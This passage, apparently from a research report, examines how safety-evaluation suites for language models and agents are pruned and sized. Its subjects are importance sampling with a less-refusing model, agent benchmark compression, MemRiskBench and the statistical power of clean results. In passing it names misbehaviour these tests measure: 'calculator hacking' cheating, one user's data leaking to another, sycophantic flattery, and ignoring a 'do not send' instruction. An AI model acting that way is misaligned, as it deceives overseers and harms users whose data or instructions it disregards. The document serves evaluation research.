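Some of those failures may be mistakes by the judge, which graded 10,000 answers per request. If it wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000, a request that never got a harmful answer would still have a 63 percent chance of counting as a failure. But false alarms can't explain most of the Llama result if the judge is about equally reliable on every model's answers. Olmo failed on only 18 percent of requests. Even if all of those failures were false alarms, the judge's error rate would be only about 1 in 50,000, and false alarms alone would make Llama-3.1-8B fail on about 18 percent of requests too.

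The number of samples per request also changed which model looked safer. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but with 1,000 it gave harmful answers to more.

A reversal like this can happen when one model's failures are more concentrated than the other's. Suppose model A fails 10 percent of the time on 20 out of 100 requests and never on the others, while model B fails 0.1 percent of the time on all 100. A's answers are then harmful 20 times as often overall. After ten tries at each request, A will have failed on about 13 requests and B on about one, but after 10,000 tries, A will have failed on 20 and B on all 100. A developer worried about ordinary users might prefer B, while one worried about a patient attacker who needs a particular answer might prefer A.

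Under the head/tail rule, A's 20 failing requests form a clear head, but B has no head. An evaluator who pruned the suite using A's results would remove 80 requests on which B can fail.

### Easy questions, repeated

Testing a model only once per question can miss mistakes as well as harmful answers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The best five models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Their failure rate therefore rose from about 3 percent to 14 percent.

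Some models had much larger gaps. In a comparison of 12 models, every model could answer correctly at least once in nearly all the groups, but the least consistent one was reliably correct in only 19 percent of them. An evaluator who dropped a question because a model had once answered it correctly would be wrongly assuming that the model would always do so.

Kelly and colleagues pruned their candidate questions by whether models failed on them. The first question in each group had to cause at least one error when five models tried it four times each. If each of the five models fails on a question once in 100 tries, the question has only an 18 percent chance of causing an error in those 20 attempts, so the filter would probably reject it. This filter is reasonable for a test meant to expose weaknesses. But turning the scores into an error rate for easy questions in general would also require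 knowing how many candidates the filter rejected.

### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

Generating 10,000 answers to each of 313 requests means generating more than 3 million per model, which would defeat the purpose of pruning for most evaluators. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reduces the number of answers needed by using importance sampling, an old statistical method for studying rare events. The researchers make a version of the model that refuses less often, sample answers from it, then correct for its higher rate of harmful answers.

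The correction is a weight on each harmful answer. If the researchers sample k answers, x₁ to xₖ, from the altered model, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from the original is

(1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Here h(xᵢ) is 1 if the judge finds the answer harmful and 0 if not, p(xᵢ) is the probability that the original model would give exactly that answer, and q(xᵢ) is the probability that the altered model would.

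Suppose harmful answers come up once in 10,000 tries with the original model and once in 10 with the altered one. An evaluator who samples 500 answers from the original has a 95 percent chance of seeing no harmful ones. The same number of samples from the altered model would include about 50. If each of those harmful answers is 1,000 times as likely to come from the altered model as from the original, each counts as 1/1,000 of a failure. The total is 0.05 failures in 500 answers, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the original model's actual rate. In practice, this weight varies from answer to answer.

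In the experiments, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than brute-force sampling to produce matching estimates. It also worked for flattery and made-up facts, which can appear in answers to harmless prompts.

However, the method works only if the altered model can give every harmful answer that the original can. If the altered model never produces some kind of harmful answer, the estimate leaves that kind out, however many answers the evaluator samples. If it produces that kind only very rarely, most estimates will be too low, and an occasional one will be far too high because a single answer gets an enormous weight.

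In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out that the earlier method built its altered model from examples of harmful answers, which can be hard to find when they are rare. Their method doesn't need such examples. They tested it on two small models, using events as rare as one in a billion whose true probabilities they could check independently. Both methods need access to the model's internal parameters, so an outside evaluator usually couldn't apply them to a commercial model.

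These probabilities could be used in forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests for its own estimates. The paper also warns that "finding one failure is not the same as estimating its probability." A team that searches for prompts that break a model learns that the model can fail, but not how often.

### Dividing the prompts by probability of failure

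An evaluator who has a probability for each prompt can apply the head/tail rule to those probabilities. In the invented example with 1,000 prompts, the mean elicitation probability is about 1.7 in 10 million. Only 19 prompts are above the mean, and they account for 99 percent of the expected failures. They include the ten prompts with the highest probabilities, so the pruned suite gives exactly the same forecast as the full one.

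A second division would leave only the 3 of the 19 prompts that are above the new mean, too few for the forecast, which needs ten. A single division can also remove too many prompts from a small suite. If the same ten worst prompts came from a suite of 100, the mean would be ten times as high and the head would contain only seven. An evaluator who wants to use the forecast should therefore keep at least ten prompts for each behaviour, even if the rule would keep fewer.

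The lognormal's poor performance is somewhat reassuring here. It used every score and still did worse than a line fitted to only ten scores, which suggests that the exact scores of the safest prompts add little to a forecast of the worst ones.

Estimating the probabilities is the hard part. If the evaluator samples 100 answers to each of the 1,000 prompts, there is a 98 percent chance that none of the 100,000 answers will be harmful, which would give every prompt an estimate of zero. If one harmful answer appears, its prompt will make up the entire head, much like the kinds of surprise that came up by chance in Koopman's fleet. To rank prompts whose harmful answers are this rare, the evaluator needs importance sampling or direct calculation.

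When failures are more common, Jones and colleagues suggest sampling a few answers to every prompt and stopping early on prompts that are unlikely to have the highest failure rates. For example, evaluators might sample 100 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, then another 900 answers to each of the 50 prompts that failed most often. That takes 145,000 answers instead of the million needed to sample 1,000 for every prompt. This method reduces the number of answers but keeps every prompt in the suite, so evaluators may still catch a prompt that becomes dangerous in the next model.

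### Recording what the evaluator removed

The forecast depends on how many prompts the evaluator originally tested, because S is a fraction of all of them. The forecast stays the same if the evaluator keeps only the 19 prompts in the head but records that there were 1,000. If somebody later mistakes the 19 for the whole suite, the worst prompt will look like a 1-in-19 event instead of a 1-in-1,000 event.

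The mistake multiplies every S by the same factor of about 53, which moves the whole line but doesn't change its slope.

| Forecast from the same 19 prompts | Original number recorded | 19 taken as the whole suite |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among 100,000 prompts | About 1 in 60 | About 1 in 8 |
| Prompts with an elicitation probability above 0.1 | About 1 in 2.6 million | About 1 in 50,000 |

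The error makes the model look more dangerous than it is. A developer who compared the result with last year's result from the full suite would conclude that the model had become much worse, when the difference came only from worse record-keeping.

A count alone is enough only if every prompt the evaluator removed had a lower probability than the ones that stayed. If a colleague also dropped prompts because they were expensive to grade or seemed repetitive, some of the highest scores may be missing, and the evaluator can't correct for that using only the count. The record should therefore include the rule for removing prompts and the model that produced the scores.

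Evaluators can test a random sample of the tail instead of removing it. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, use importance sampling to choose prompts rather than answers, concentrating on the prompts most likely to fail. The estimate is unbiased only if every prompt that can fail has some chance of being selected. Dropping a prompt reduces that chance to zero, and no weighting can correct for this.

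Suppose an evaluator has 50 prompts in the head and 950 in the tail. Each run could include all 50 head prompts and 95 drawn at random from the tail. If each tail failure counted ten times, the estimated number of failures would be right on average, and a run would use 145 prompts instead of 1,000. Individual runs would be noisy, since a rare failure would count either ten times or not at all. The evaluator could also rotate through the tail, so that every tail prompt comes up once in ten runs.

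Kim and colleagues' results show why it would be risky to choose the sample by judgment. They varied the names and numbers in simple arithmetic problems to produce about 100,000 versions of each. In three cases, a single value, such as the fraction 2/7, appeared in 81 to 86 percent of a model's failures. The failed versions looked no harder than the rest. An evaluator who kept a few typical versions of each problem would probably have left out the value linked to most of the failures.

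### Reworded prompts and new models

An estimated probability of failure applies only to the exact wording tested. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, another model rewrote 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more likely to produce harmful answers. The rewrites often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, rewording raised Phi-4's estimated probability from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000.

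The highest of 25 estimates could partly be luck, so the researchers retested 100 requests with fresh samples. In 100 tries, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 11 percent of the original requests and to 61 percent of the worst rewrites. A low probability of a harmful answer is therefore a weak reason to drop a request. It would be safer to test several wordings and rank the request by the worst one. It would also be unwise to remove prompts merely because they mean the same thing as others.

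The researchers then used 30 percent of the rewrites to forecast the worst-case risk for the other 70 percent, and the forecasts were accurate. But they had split the rewrites at random, so most of the prompts in the larger group were new wordings of requests they had already tested in the smaller one. The result is weaker evidence that the forecasts would be accurate for requests on new subjects.

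Results from an old model may also be a poor guide to a new one. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts test set consists of real user prompts that made earlier models misbehave, so it resembles the head of a list ranked by past failures. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared this set with a uniform sample of real conversations in which the new model rewrote the last answer. For kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the challenging prompts predicted the direction of the change 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance, while the uniform sample predicted it 92 percent of the time.

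This suggests that a suite built from past failures can't replace a sample of everything people ask. It wasn't a test of the head/tail rule, though, because OpenAI chose the prompts for difficulty and didn't divide a full list at the mean.

Even a uniform sample can give a wrong estimate. Most of Williams and colleagues' forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate, but they predicted 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking", a type of cheating, per 100,000 answers, and the real figure was 35. They attribute this mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments, which affected how the model used its tools. They could detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least about 0.003 percent of conversations, so up to about 30,000 cases in a billion conversations could go undetected.

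Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same source, though they acknowledge that attackers may adapt to a model and that users may find new uses for it. The probabilities in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* also depend on where the prompts come from, and the paper explicitly treats them as reference measures for a stated set of prompts, not as estimates of how often something will happen in real use. They changed substantially when the researchers generated prompts differently.

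### Probabilities that ignore severity

Neither the elicitation probability nor the importance sampling estimate depends on how much harm an answer would do. The StrongREJECT requests include one for help posting fake bad reviews of a rival bar and one for household cleaners that would poison a neighbour's dog. The judge grades how much an answer would help the person carry out the request, so a full plan for the reviews counts as a failure, while a vague answer about the poison may not.

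The problem is smaller in Jones and colleagues' misuse forecasts because they made a separate forecast for each substance, and most failures within one forecast would reveal similar information. The problem becomes serious if an evaluator puts all the prompts in one list. The rule would then keep a prompt that often produces insults and drop one that very rarely produces instructions for a biological weapon, just as dividing the invented suite by frequency removed type 900.

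An evaluator can avoid this by applying the rule to each failure type separately, so that prompts about insults are never ranked against prompts about weapons. This leaves more prompts to run, since every failure type keeps some, including types that have never occurred. If there are too many types, the evaluator would have to choose among them by expected harm or exempt the most serious ones from pruning.

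*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* includes severity more directly, by estimating the probability that an answer exceeds a severity threshold. It reaches very rare answers through a series of lower thresholds. If 10 percent of answers pass the first threshold, 10 percent of those pass the second and 10 percent of those pass the third, then 1 in 1,000 answers passes all three. The method works for the paper's examples, overlong and repetitive answers, because an answer can be slightly or far too long. It would be harder to apply to answers that give dangerous instructions, because a model may refuse completely on one try and answer in full on the next, with few partial failures to guide the search.

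## Cutting an agent benchmark to a fifth of its size

Testing an AI agent costs much more than sampling thousands of short answers to one prompt, because the agent works through each task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) collects the costs of running agents on seven benchmarks. The median costs of one run on each add up to about $800, and a single run on GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks, cost as much as $2,829. An evaluator who can afford only a fifth of the tasks has to decide which ones to keep.

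Researchers call this benchmark compression. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on it and gives a common definition, under which a compressed test should cost less than the full one and produce nearly the same result, usually a model's average score or rank. The definition doesn't require the smaller test to reveal the same failures, so a subset that misses every grave failure can still meet it.

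### Average scores and rankings

A subset of tasks can preserve the ranking of agents without preserving their scores. If the tasks are unusually easy, every agent might score ten points too high while the order stays the same. Ndzomga tested subsets on agents whose results had not been used to select the tasks, including newer agents and ones built with different software around the model. With the best selection method for each benchmark, the rank correlation with the full benchmark stayed between 0.90 and 0.96, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The share of variation in the full scores that the subsets predicted fell from 90 percent in the easiest test to 54 percent in the hardest.

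A ranking is enough for someone choosing between two agents, but a developer deciding whether to release an agent needs to know how often it leaks data, not just that it does so less often than its rivals. Ndzomga accepts this limit and advises against using the method for claims about absolute capability.

Some methods skip whole benchmarks. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) used the scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks to show that a model's scores on five benchmarks can predict its other public scores with a median error of about 4 points. They add that a benchmark with predictable scores can still be necessary, because running it can show where a model fails.

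### Random subsets, and choosing the best of 128

The simplest way to choose tasks is at random. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found that most random subsets estimate scores well, but a few give badly wrong estimates. Because models tend to fail on the same tasks, a subset that happens to be easy inflates all their scores at once, and testing more models doesn't average the error away.

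The typical size of this shared error is

σ · √((N−k)/(k(N−1))) · √(r + (1−r)/M),

where N is the number of tasks in the full benchmark, k is the number kept, M is the number of models, σ is the standard deviation of a model's results from task to task, and r is the average correlation between the models' results. Suppose 100 models each pass about 75 percent of 500 tasks, and an evaluator keeps 100 tasks. If the models failed independently, the shared error would typically be about 0.4 percentage points. With a correlation of 0.3, it is about 2.1 points, and roughly one subset in 20 would shift the average score by more than 4 points.

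Ling and colleagues designed a method called BestRand to avoid the bad draws. With its usual settings, it works as follows:

1. Draw a random pool of tasks four times as large as the subset, or use the whole benchmark if that is smaller.
2. Run five "probe" models on the pool and record their average scores.
3. Draw 128 random subsets from the pool.
4. Keep the subset on which the probe models' averages come closest to their averages on the pool, and run all other models on that subset only.

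On ten agent benchmarks cut to a fifth of their size, BestRand had an average error of 3.1 points, compared with 3.7 for a single random draw. Two more elaborate methods did slightly worse than the random draw. Across all 70 benchmarks in the study, BestRand was about half as likely as these three alternatives to produce a large error.

This improves score estimates, but it does nothing to keep tasks that reveal rare failures. Suppose a probe model fails exactly one of the 400 tasks in the pool, so its average is 99.75 percent. It would score 99 percent on a subset of 100 that includes the failed task, which is 0.75 points off, and 100 percent on a subset without it, which is 0.25 points off. All else being equal, BestRand would choose the subset without the failed task. A random fifth of a benchmark already omits any given task four times out of five.

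### Keeping the tasks of middling difficulty

Ndzomga's own method keeps only tasks that between 30 and 70 percent of earlier agents passed. It comes from item response theory, which test designers use to work out how much each question reveals about a person's ability. In a simple version of the theory, a task with pass rate p provides information in proportion to

p(1−p).

A task's pass rate multiplied by its fail rate is 0.25 when half the agents pass and 0.0475 when 95 percent do. A task that every agent passes can't distinguish between them.

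The filter removed 44 to 70 percent of the tasks and still gave an average rank correlation of 0.94, with a worst case of 0.87. For random subsets of the same size, the correlation fell as low as 0.54. One benchmark had only four tasks in the range, too few for the filter to work.

The filter is a problem for safety testing because, by design, it removes the tests nearly every model passes. Suppose 49 out of 50 agents refuse to send one customer's records to another customer. The test has a 98 percent pass rate, so the filter removes it, although the fiftieth agent is the one an evaluator most needs to find. The filter also removes tests for failures that developers have largely fixed, even though those failures can return, and tests that more than 70 percent of agents fail. Ndzomga recommends running the full benchmark occasionally, which would catch some of these problems, but not between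 runs.

*Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn et al., 2026) tested a version of the filter that first runs the tasks with pass rates closest to 50 percent. After a fifth of the tasks, the filter had found fewer failures than random sampling on eight of ten agent benchmarks. The two exceptions were the only benchmarks on which the typical agent failed less than half the tasks. This makes sense because tasks with a 50 percent pass rate are easier than average on a hard benchmark, so they produce fewer failures, and harder than average on an easy one.

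Most models pass most tests in many safety suites, so the filter might well find more failures there than random sampling would. But about half of all models would already show those failures, and the evaluator probably knows about them.

Asgari and colleagues also had an AI judge rate the difficulty of each task in advance, then ran the hardest ones first. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, this method found 53 failures in 100 tasks, compared with 27 for random sampling. But its estimate of the typical agent's success rate was off by 26 percentage points, compared with 3 for random sampling. A subset that is good for finding failures can therefore give a poor estimate of an agent's score. Difficulty also doesn't measure severity, since an agent can fail disastrously on an easy task.

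### A benchmark of memory failures

In *MemRiskBench*, Jiang, Yuan and Li (2026) made the most direct attempt to keep dangerous failures in a compressed benchmark. They worried that agents that remember earlier conversations can fail in rare but harmful ways, and that evaluators who run only a fifth of a benchmark tend to miss those failures. (Jianhua Jiang isn't the geographer who devised head/tail breaks.)

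Their benchmark has 120 scripted episodes of 5 to 25 turns, with 24 episodes for each of five failure types:

- **Stale memory:** the agent uses an old fact, such as a former address, after somebody has updated it.
- **Conflicting memory:** the agent chooses wrongly between two incompatible facts, although the episode includes a rule for choosing.
- **Leakage:** the agent uses one user's information where it has no permission to.
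- **Revoked memory:** the agent uses something it was told to delete.
- **Constraint decay:** the agent breaks an earlier instruction, such as "do not send", after some unrelated conversation.

Jiang and colleagues ran five small models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and scored them with fixed rules instead of an AI judge. The table shows how many of the 24 episodes each model passed.

| Failure type | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Phi-3.5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | Failures in 120 runs |
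|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stale memory | 17 | 19 | 18 | 18 | 15 | 33 |
| Conflicting memory | 14 | 18 | 20 | 19 | 18 | 31 |
| Leakage | 1 | 3 | 9 | 10 | 6 | 91 |
| Revoked memory | 15 | 19 | 18 | 21 | 17 | 30 |
| Constraint decay | 24 | 22 | 22 | 21 | 22 | 9 |
| All types (of 120) | 71 | 81 | 87 | 89 | 78 | 194 of 600 |

In the paper's table, the smallest Qwen model passed 4 percent of the leakage episodes and failed the other 96 percent. According to the paper's summary, however, a model with 78 percent average accuracy may still leak data in 4 percent of episodes. Some of the failures in the table may have been harmless, since the default scoring counts a refusal as a failure even when refusing is the safe choice. Even so, leakage was the most common failure in this benchmark, so the benchmark can't show whether a method preserves rare leaks.

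### The selector and its results

To choose a subset S, Jiang and colleagues give it a score that is the sum of three parts:

Ψ(S) = rank correlation + coverage of failure types + detection of high-risk models.

The rank correlation compares the order of the five models on the subset with their order on the full benchmark. Coverage is the share of the five failure types that the subset represents. The two models with the lowest pass rates count as high-risk, and detection is the share of those two that the subset also identifies. All three parts have equal weight and a maximum of 1. The selector starts with an empty subset and repeatedly adds the episode that raises the score most, until the subset has 24 episodes.

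Coverage probably requires more than including one episode of each type. If that were enough, random subsets of 24 episodes would almost always cover every type, and their average coverage would exceed 0.99, but the paper reports 0.942. Perhaps a type counts only if at least one model fails one of the chosen episodes.

| Method for choosing 24 episodes | Rank correlation | Coverage of types | High-risk models detected | Coverage of failures |
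|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.733 | 0.942 | 0.600 | 0.201 |
| Balanced by failure type | 0.698 | 1.000 | 0.345 | 0.178 |
| Difficulty | 0.821 | 0.800 | 1.000 | 0.316 |
| Clustering on all features | 0.962 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.289 |
| Disagreement between models | 0.975 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.289 |
| Clustering on trace features | 0.975 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.316 |
| Risk-preserving selector | 0.975 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.316 |

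The selector appears to beat random sampling by a wide margin, and sampling balanced by failure type by an even wider one. Jiang and colleagues conclude that it keeps the ranking, the failure types and the high-risk models at a fifth of the cost.

### Does the selector preserve risk?

The selector chose its episodes to maximise the first three columns, which are also the main evidence that it works. The random and balanced subsets were not chosen this way. Jiang and colleagues left out each model in turn when they measured how much the models disagreed on each episode. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the search still selects for agreement with a ranking it already has.

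With only five models, the results are also very coarse. Two rankings that agree completely except for a tie in one of them have a rank correlation of 0.975. Detection can only be 0, 0.5 or 1 for any one subset.

The "high-risk" models are the bottom two of five, so two would get the label even if all five were safe, and only two would get it if all five were dangerous. By the pass counts in the table, the two are Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-3B. Qwen2.5-3B isn't labelled high-risk, although it failed 21 of the 24 leakage episodes, three more than Llama did. Phi-3.5-mini has the best total, although it broke the most constraints of any model. Detection also depends on the same ranking as the first column, so two of the three parts of the score measure much the same thing.

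The poor result for balanced subsets is puzzling. They detected 0.345 of the high-risk models, less than the 0.4 expected from picking two of the five models at random. Since the full benchmark has equal numbers of each type, a balanced subset should estimate the benchmark's overall pass rates at least as well as a random subset does. The low figure might come from a detail such as how the analysis breaks ties, so it is weak evidence against balancing a suite by failure type.

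A simpler method, clustering on trace features (properties taken from the logs of each run), matches the selector in every column of the table. Another, choosing the episodes on which the models disagree most, matches it in every column but the last. The paper's text says that clustering on trace features "loses half the high-risk models", but the table lists a perfect 1.000 for that method and 0.500 for clustering on all features. If the table is right, the paper has no evidence that its selector is better than clustering on trace features.

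More worryingly, the last column suggests that the selector dropped all 44 episodes that every model passed. The values 0.316 and 0.289 are 24/76 and 22/76, rounded. They would fit if coverage of failures means the share of failed episodes that a subset includes, and if 76 of the 120 episodes were failed by at least one model. All 24 episodes in the selector's subset would then come from those 76. If so, the selector, like the mid-difficulty filter, removed the tests most likely to reveal a new failure in the next model.

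A better test is to choose a subset without using a model's results, then see how that model does on it. Jiang and colleagues did this once, leaving out Qwen2.5-1.5B. Of the 24 episodes chosen, 20 were about conflicting memories, and each of the other four types had one. Qwen2.5-1.5B had the worst leakage results, but the subset tested it on only one leakage episode. The subset made this high-risk model look better, with a score of 0.812 compared with 0.775 on the full benchmark. Jiang and colleagues treat this as a rough check and don't claim that it shows how the method would work on new models, but it is the test closest to real use.

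Finally, the benchmark has no rare failure types, because each type has 24 episodes. If one type had only 3 of the 120 episodes, a random fifth would contain none of them 51 percent of the time. Such a benchmark would be a more demanding test of whether a selector preserves risk.

### What the head/tail rule would keep

Nobody has applied the head/tail rule to this benchmark, but we can get some idea of what it would keep from the pass counts. An episode's failure density is the fraction of models that fail it, and the average over all 120 episodes is 194/600, or 0.32. The head would contain the episodes above this average, which are those that at least two of the five models fail.

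An episode is in the head if at least two models fail it. There were only 9 constraint-decay failures, so at most 4 of the 24 constraint-decay episodes could be in the head. A leakage episode stays out of the head only if four or five models pass it. There were 29 leakage passes, enough to keep out at most 7 of the 24 episodes, so at least 17 would be in the head. Across all five types, the head could contain anywhere from 24 to 74 episodes. The 40 percent condition allows at most 48, so the rule might not apply.

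Dividing the five failure types instead gives a definite answer. They average 38.8 failures each, and only leakage is above that average. The head is therefore the 24 leakage episodes, which happen to be exactly a fifth of the benchmark and contain 47 percent of all failures.

This subset would rank the models well. Their order by leakage episodes passed is the same as their order by all episodes passed, except that Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B swap places. The rank correlation is 0.9, compared with an average of 0.733 for random subsets. The subset would detect one of the two high-risk models. But it would not test the other four failure types, including constraint decay, in which a model might send a message the user had explicitly forbidden.

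The rule keeps the leakage tests here because leakage is common. Jiang and colleagues also regard leaking one user's data to another as more serious than using a stale address, but the rule doesn't take severity into account. If developers reduced leakage from 91 failures to 5, the average would fall to 21.6 failures and leakage would move to the tail. Three of the five types (stale, conflicting and revoked memories) would then be above the average, which is too many to meet the 40 percent condition, but an evaluator who divided the list anyway would drop the leakage tests.

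### A minimum for each failure type

Coverage is still the most useful idea in *MemRiskBench*, but it would work better as a fixed requirement than as one term in the paper's score. Losing a failure type lowers that score by 0.2, so the selector could drop a type if doing so improved the ranking enough. An evaluator could instead require a minimum number of tests for each type and use a compression method only to choose the rest. With 24 episodes and a minimum of four per type, the requirement would take up 20 episodes and leave four for the compression method to choose.

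The minimum number of episodes per type should be more than one. If a model fails 10 percent of the possible episodes of some type, a single episode has a 10 percent chance of revealing the problem, and four have a 34 percent chance.

One method that Asgari and colleagues tested suggests that a subset can cover a benchmark broadly and still estimate scores well. Category Partition groups tasks by features such as subject and length, then takes one task from each group in turn. It divides SWE-bench Verified into 89 groups, 30 of which contain only one task. A subset of 100 tasks therefore covers every group, including all 30 single-task groups, while a random subset of the same size would include about six of those 30. The estimated success rate was typically off by 1.8 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for random sampling. The method reduced the cost of testing one agent from $225 to $47.

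Category Partition had the lowest typical error on five of the ten benchmarks, but did much worse than random sampling on a set of programming contest problems. It also groups tasks by what they look like, which may have little to do with what could go wrong. A safety evaluator would have to group tests by failure type instead, and the minimum number of tests per group would limit how far the suite could shrink. With 1,000 failure types and a minimum of four tests each, the suite would need at least 4,000 tests.

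Pruning for variety alone can also remove important tests. In *Consistent and Distinctive*, Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues (2026) try to keep as many prompts as possible with no two too similar in meaning. At moderate settings, this removed 37 to 45 percent of the prompts and barely changed the rankings of 66 models. They warn that aggressive pruning may lose prompts that test rare but important abilities, and that in safety-critical evaluations, unusual cases "should not be discarded in favor of coverage uniformity." Cutting a benchmark to a fifth of its size removes 80 percent of its prompts, which is at the low end of the range they call aggressive, about 80 to 93 percent.

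## What a clean result on a few hundred prompts can show

An evaluator who cuts a suite to a fifth of its size will see fewer failures, and for some failure types none. A clean result like this may mean the model is safe, or only that the suite was too small to catch the failure. Which is more likely depends on how many prompts the evaluator ran and how rare the failure is.

If a model gives harmful answers to a fraction p of prompts, and each prompt is an independent try, the chance of a clean result on n prompts is

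(1 − p)^n.

A model with a harm rate of 1 percent has only a 0.5 percent chance of getting through 520 prompts without a failure. On 104 prompts, a fifth as many, it has a 35 percent chance. For a model with a harm rate of 0.1 percent, the chance is 59 percent on 520 prompts and 90 percent on 104, so even the larger suite would usually miss the problem.

### How much a clean result should change an evaluator's mind

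Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares two possibilities. Either the model's true harm rate is p, which is too high, or it is rp, which is acceptable. The number r lies between 0 and 1. Kaur mostly sets it to 0.5, so that the acceptable rate is half the excessive one. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean result at the high rate divided by its probability at the acceptable rate:

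Λ₀ = ((1 − p)/(1 − rp))^n.

After a clean result, the evaluator multiplies the odds that the model is too dangerous by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 means the clean result is strong evidence of safety.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If p is 1 percent, the ratio for a clean result is 0.07, and an evaluator who started at 50 percent for each possibility should lower the chance of the high rate to about 7 percent. If p is 0.1 percent, the ratio is 0.77, and the chance falls only to 44 percent.

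The evaluator also has to decide how small the ratio must be before a clean result counts as useful. Kaur calls this threshold τ. A τ of 0.5 means that the result must at least halve the odds. For small harm rates, the logarithm of the ratio is about −np(1 − r), so the lowest harm rate at which n prompts can meet the threshold is

p_min ≈ −ln τ / (n(1 − r)).

With τ and r both at 0.5, the limit is about 1.39/n, or 0.27 percent for 520 prompts. Kaur says a suite can certify rates above this limit. "Certify" is a strong word, because a clean result that only just meets the threshold lowers the probability of the high rate from 50 to 33 percent, and the alternative is a rate half as high, not zero.

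A stricter threshold makes sense when releasing an unsafe model would do more damage. Kaur sets τ to 1/(L·O₀), where L is the harm from releasing an unsafe model divided by the harm from needlessly delaying a safe one, and O₀ is the odds, before the test, that the model is unsafe. The table shows how many failure-free prompts the evaluator would need when r is 0.5.

| Effect of a clean result on the odds | Harm rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
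|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves them (τ = 0.5) | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Cuts them tenfold (τ = 0.1) | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cuts them a hundredfold (τ = 0.01) | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Someone who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay needs the numbers of prompts in the last row. Failures that are both rare and severe therefore need the most prompts. An evaluator who divides a suite by frequency and drops the tail removes all the prompts that test for them.

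### When one failure is stronger evidence

If exactly one of the n prompts produces a failure, the likelihood ratio is

Λ₁ = (1/r)·((1 − p)/(1 − rp))^(n − 1).

With 520 prompts and a p of 0.1 percent, one failure multiplies the odds of danger by 1.54, while a clean result divides them by only 1.30. The two results are equally strong evidence at a p of about 0.13 percent, and below that the failure is stronger.

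Above that rate, Kaur finds that a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure, and at 1 percent it is 1.4 times as strong. But an evaluator would expect about five failures in 520 prompts at a harm rate of 1 percent, and between two and three at half that rate. Seeing only one is therefore also evidence for the lower rate, as Kaur acknowledges. The two results favor different rates, with the clean one stronger, only when p is between about 0.13 and 0.27 percent.

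### Eight suites, judged by their size

Kaur then audited eight evaluation suites, using only the number of prompts in each and assuming the same harm rates for all of them. The audit therefore shows what a suite of a given size could detect, not what anyone found by running it.

This table covers the five suites Kaur names. The last column is the highest harm rate compatible with a clean result at 95 percent confidence.

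| Suite | Prompts | Chance of a clean result if the harm rate is 1% | Chance if it is 0.1% | Upper bound after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 8% | 78% | 1.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 4% | 73% | 0.95% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 2% | 67% | 0.75% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.5% | 59% | 0.57% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | Almost 0% | 12% | 0.14% |

A model with a harm rate of 1 percent would have less than a 5 percent chance of a clean result on seven of the eight suites. To keep that chance below 5 percent for a model with a harm rate of 0.1 percent, a suite would need about 3,000 prompts, which is more than any of the eight has.

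The suites do worse at comparing models. If a new model's harm rate is 0.5 percent and the old one's was 1 percent, AdvBench has a 23 percent chance of detecting the improvement. Across the suites, that chance ranges from 15 percent for XSTest to 59 percent for SafetyBench. Raising it to 80 percent would take about 3,700 prompts per model. A suite can therefore be big enough to show that a model's harm rate is probably below 1 percent but too small to show which of two models is safer.

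XSTest and SafetyBench fit awkwardly in this list. The 250 XSTest prompts are safe requests that a model ought to answer, so a failure is a needless refusal. SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge about safety. Kaur includes them because developers cite all eight suites as evidence that a model is safe enough to release.

### What pruning does to the bounds

The upper bound in the table is the harm rate at which a clean result would have only a 5 percent chance of happening:

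1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For more than a few dozen prompts, this bound is close to 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three. Cutting 520 prompts to 104 raises the bound from 0.57 to 2.8 percent. With τ and r at 0.5, it also raises the lowest certifiable rate from about 0.27 to 1.3 percent.

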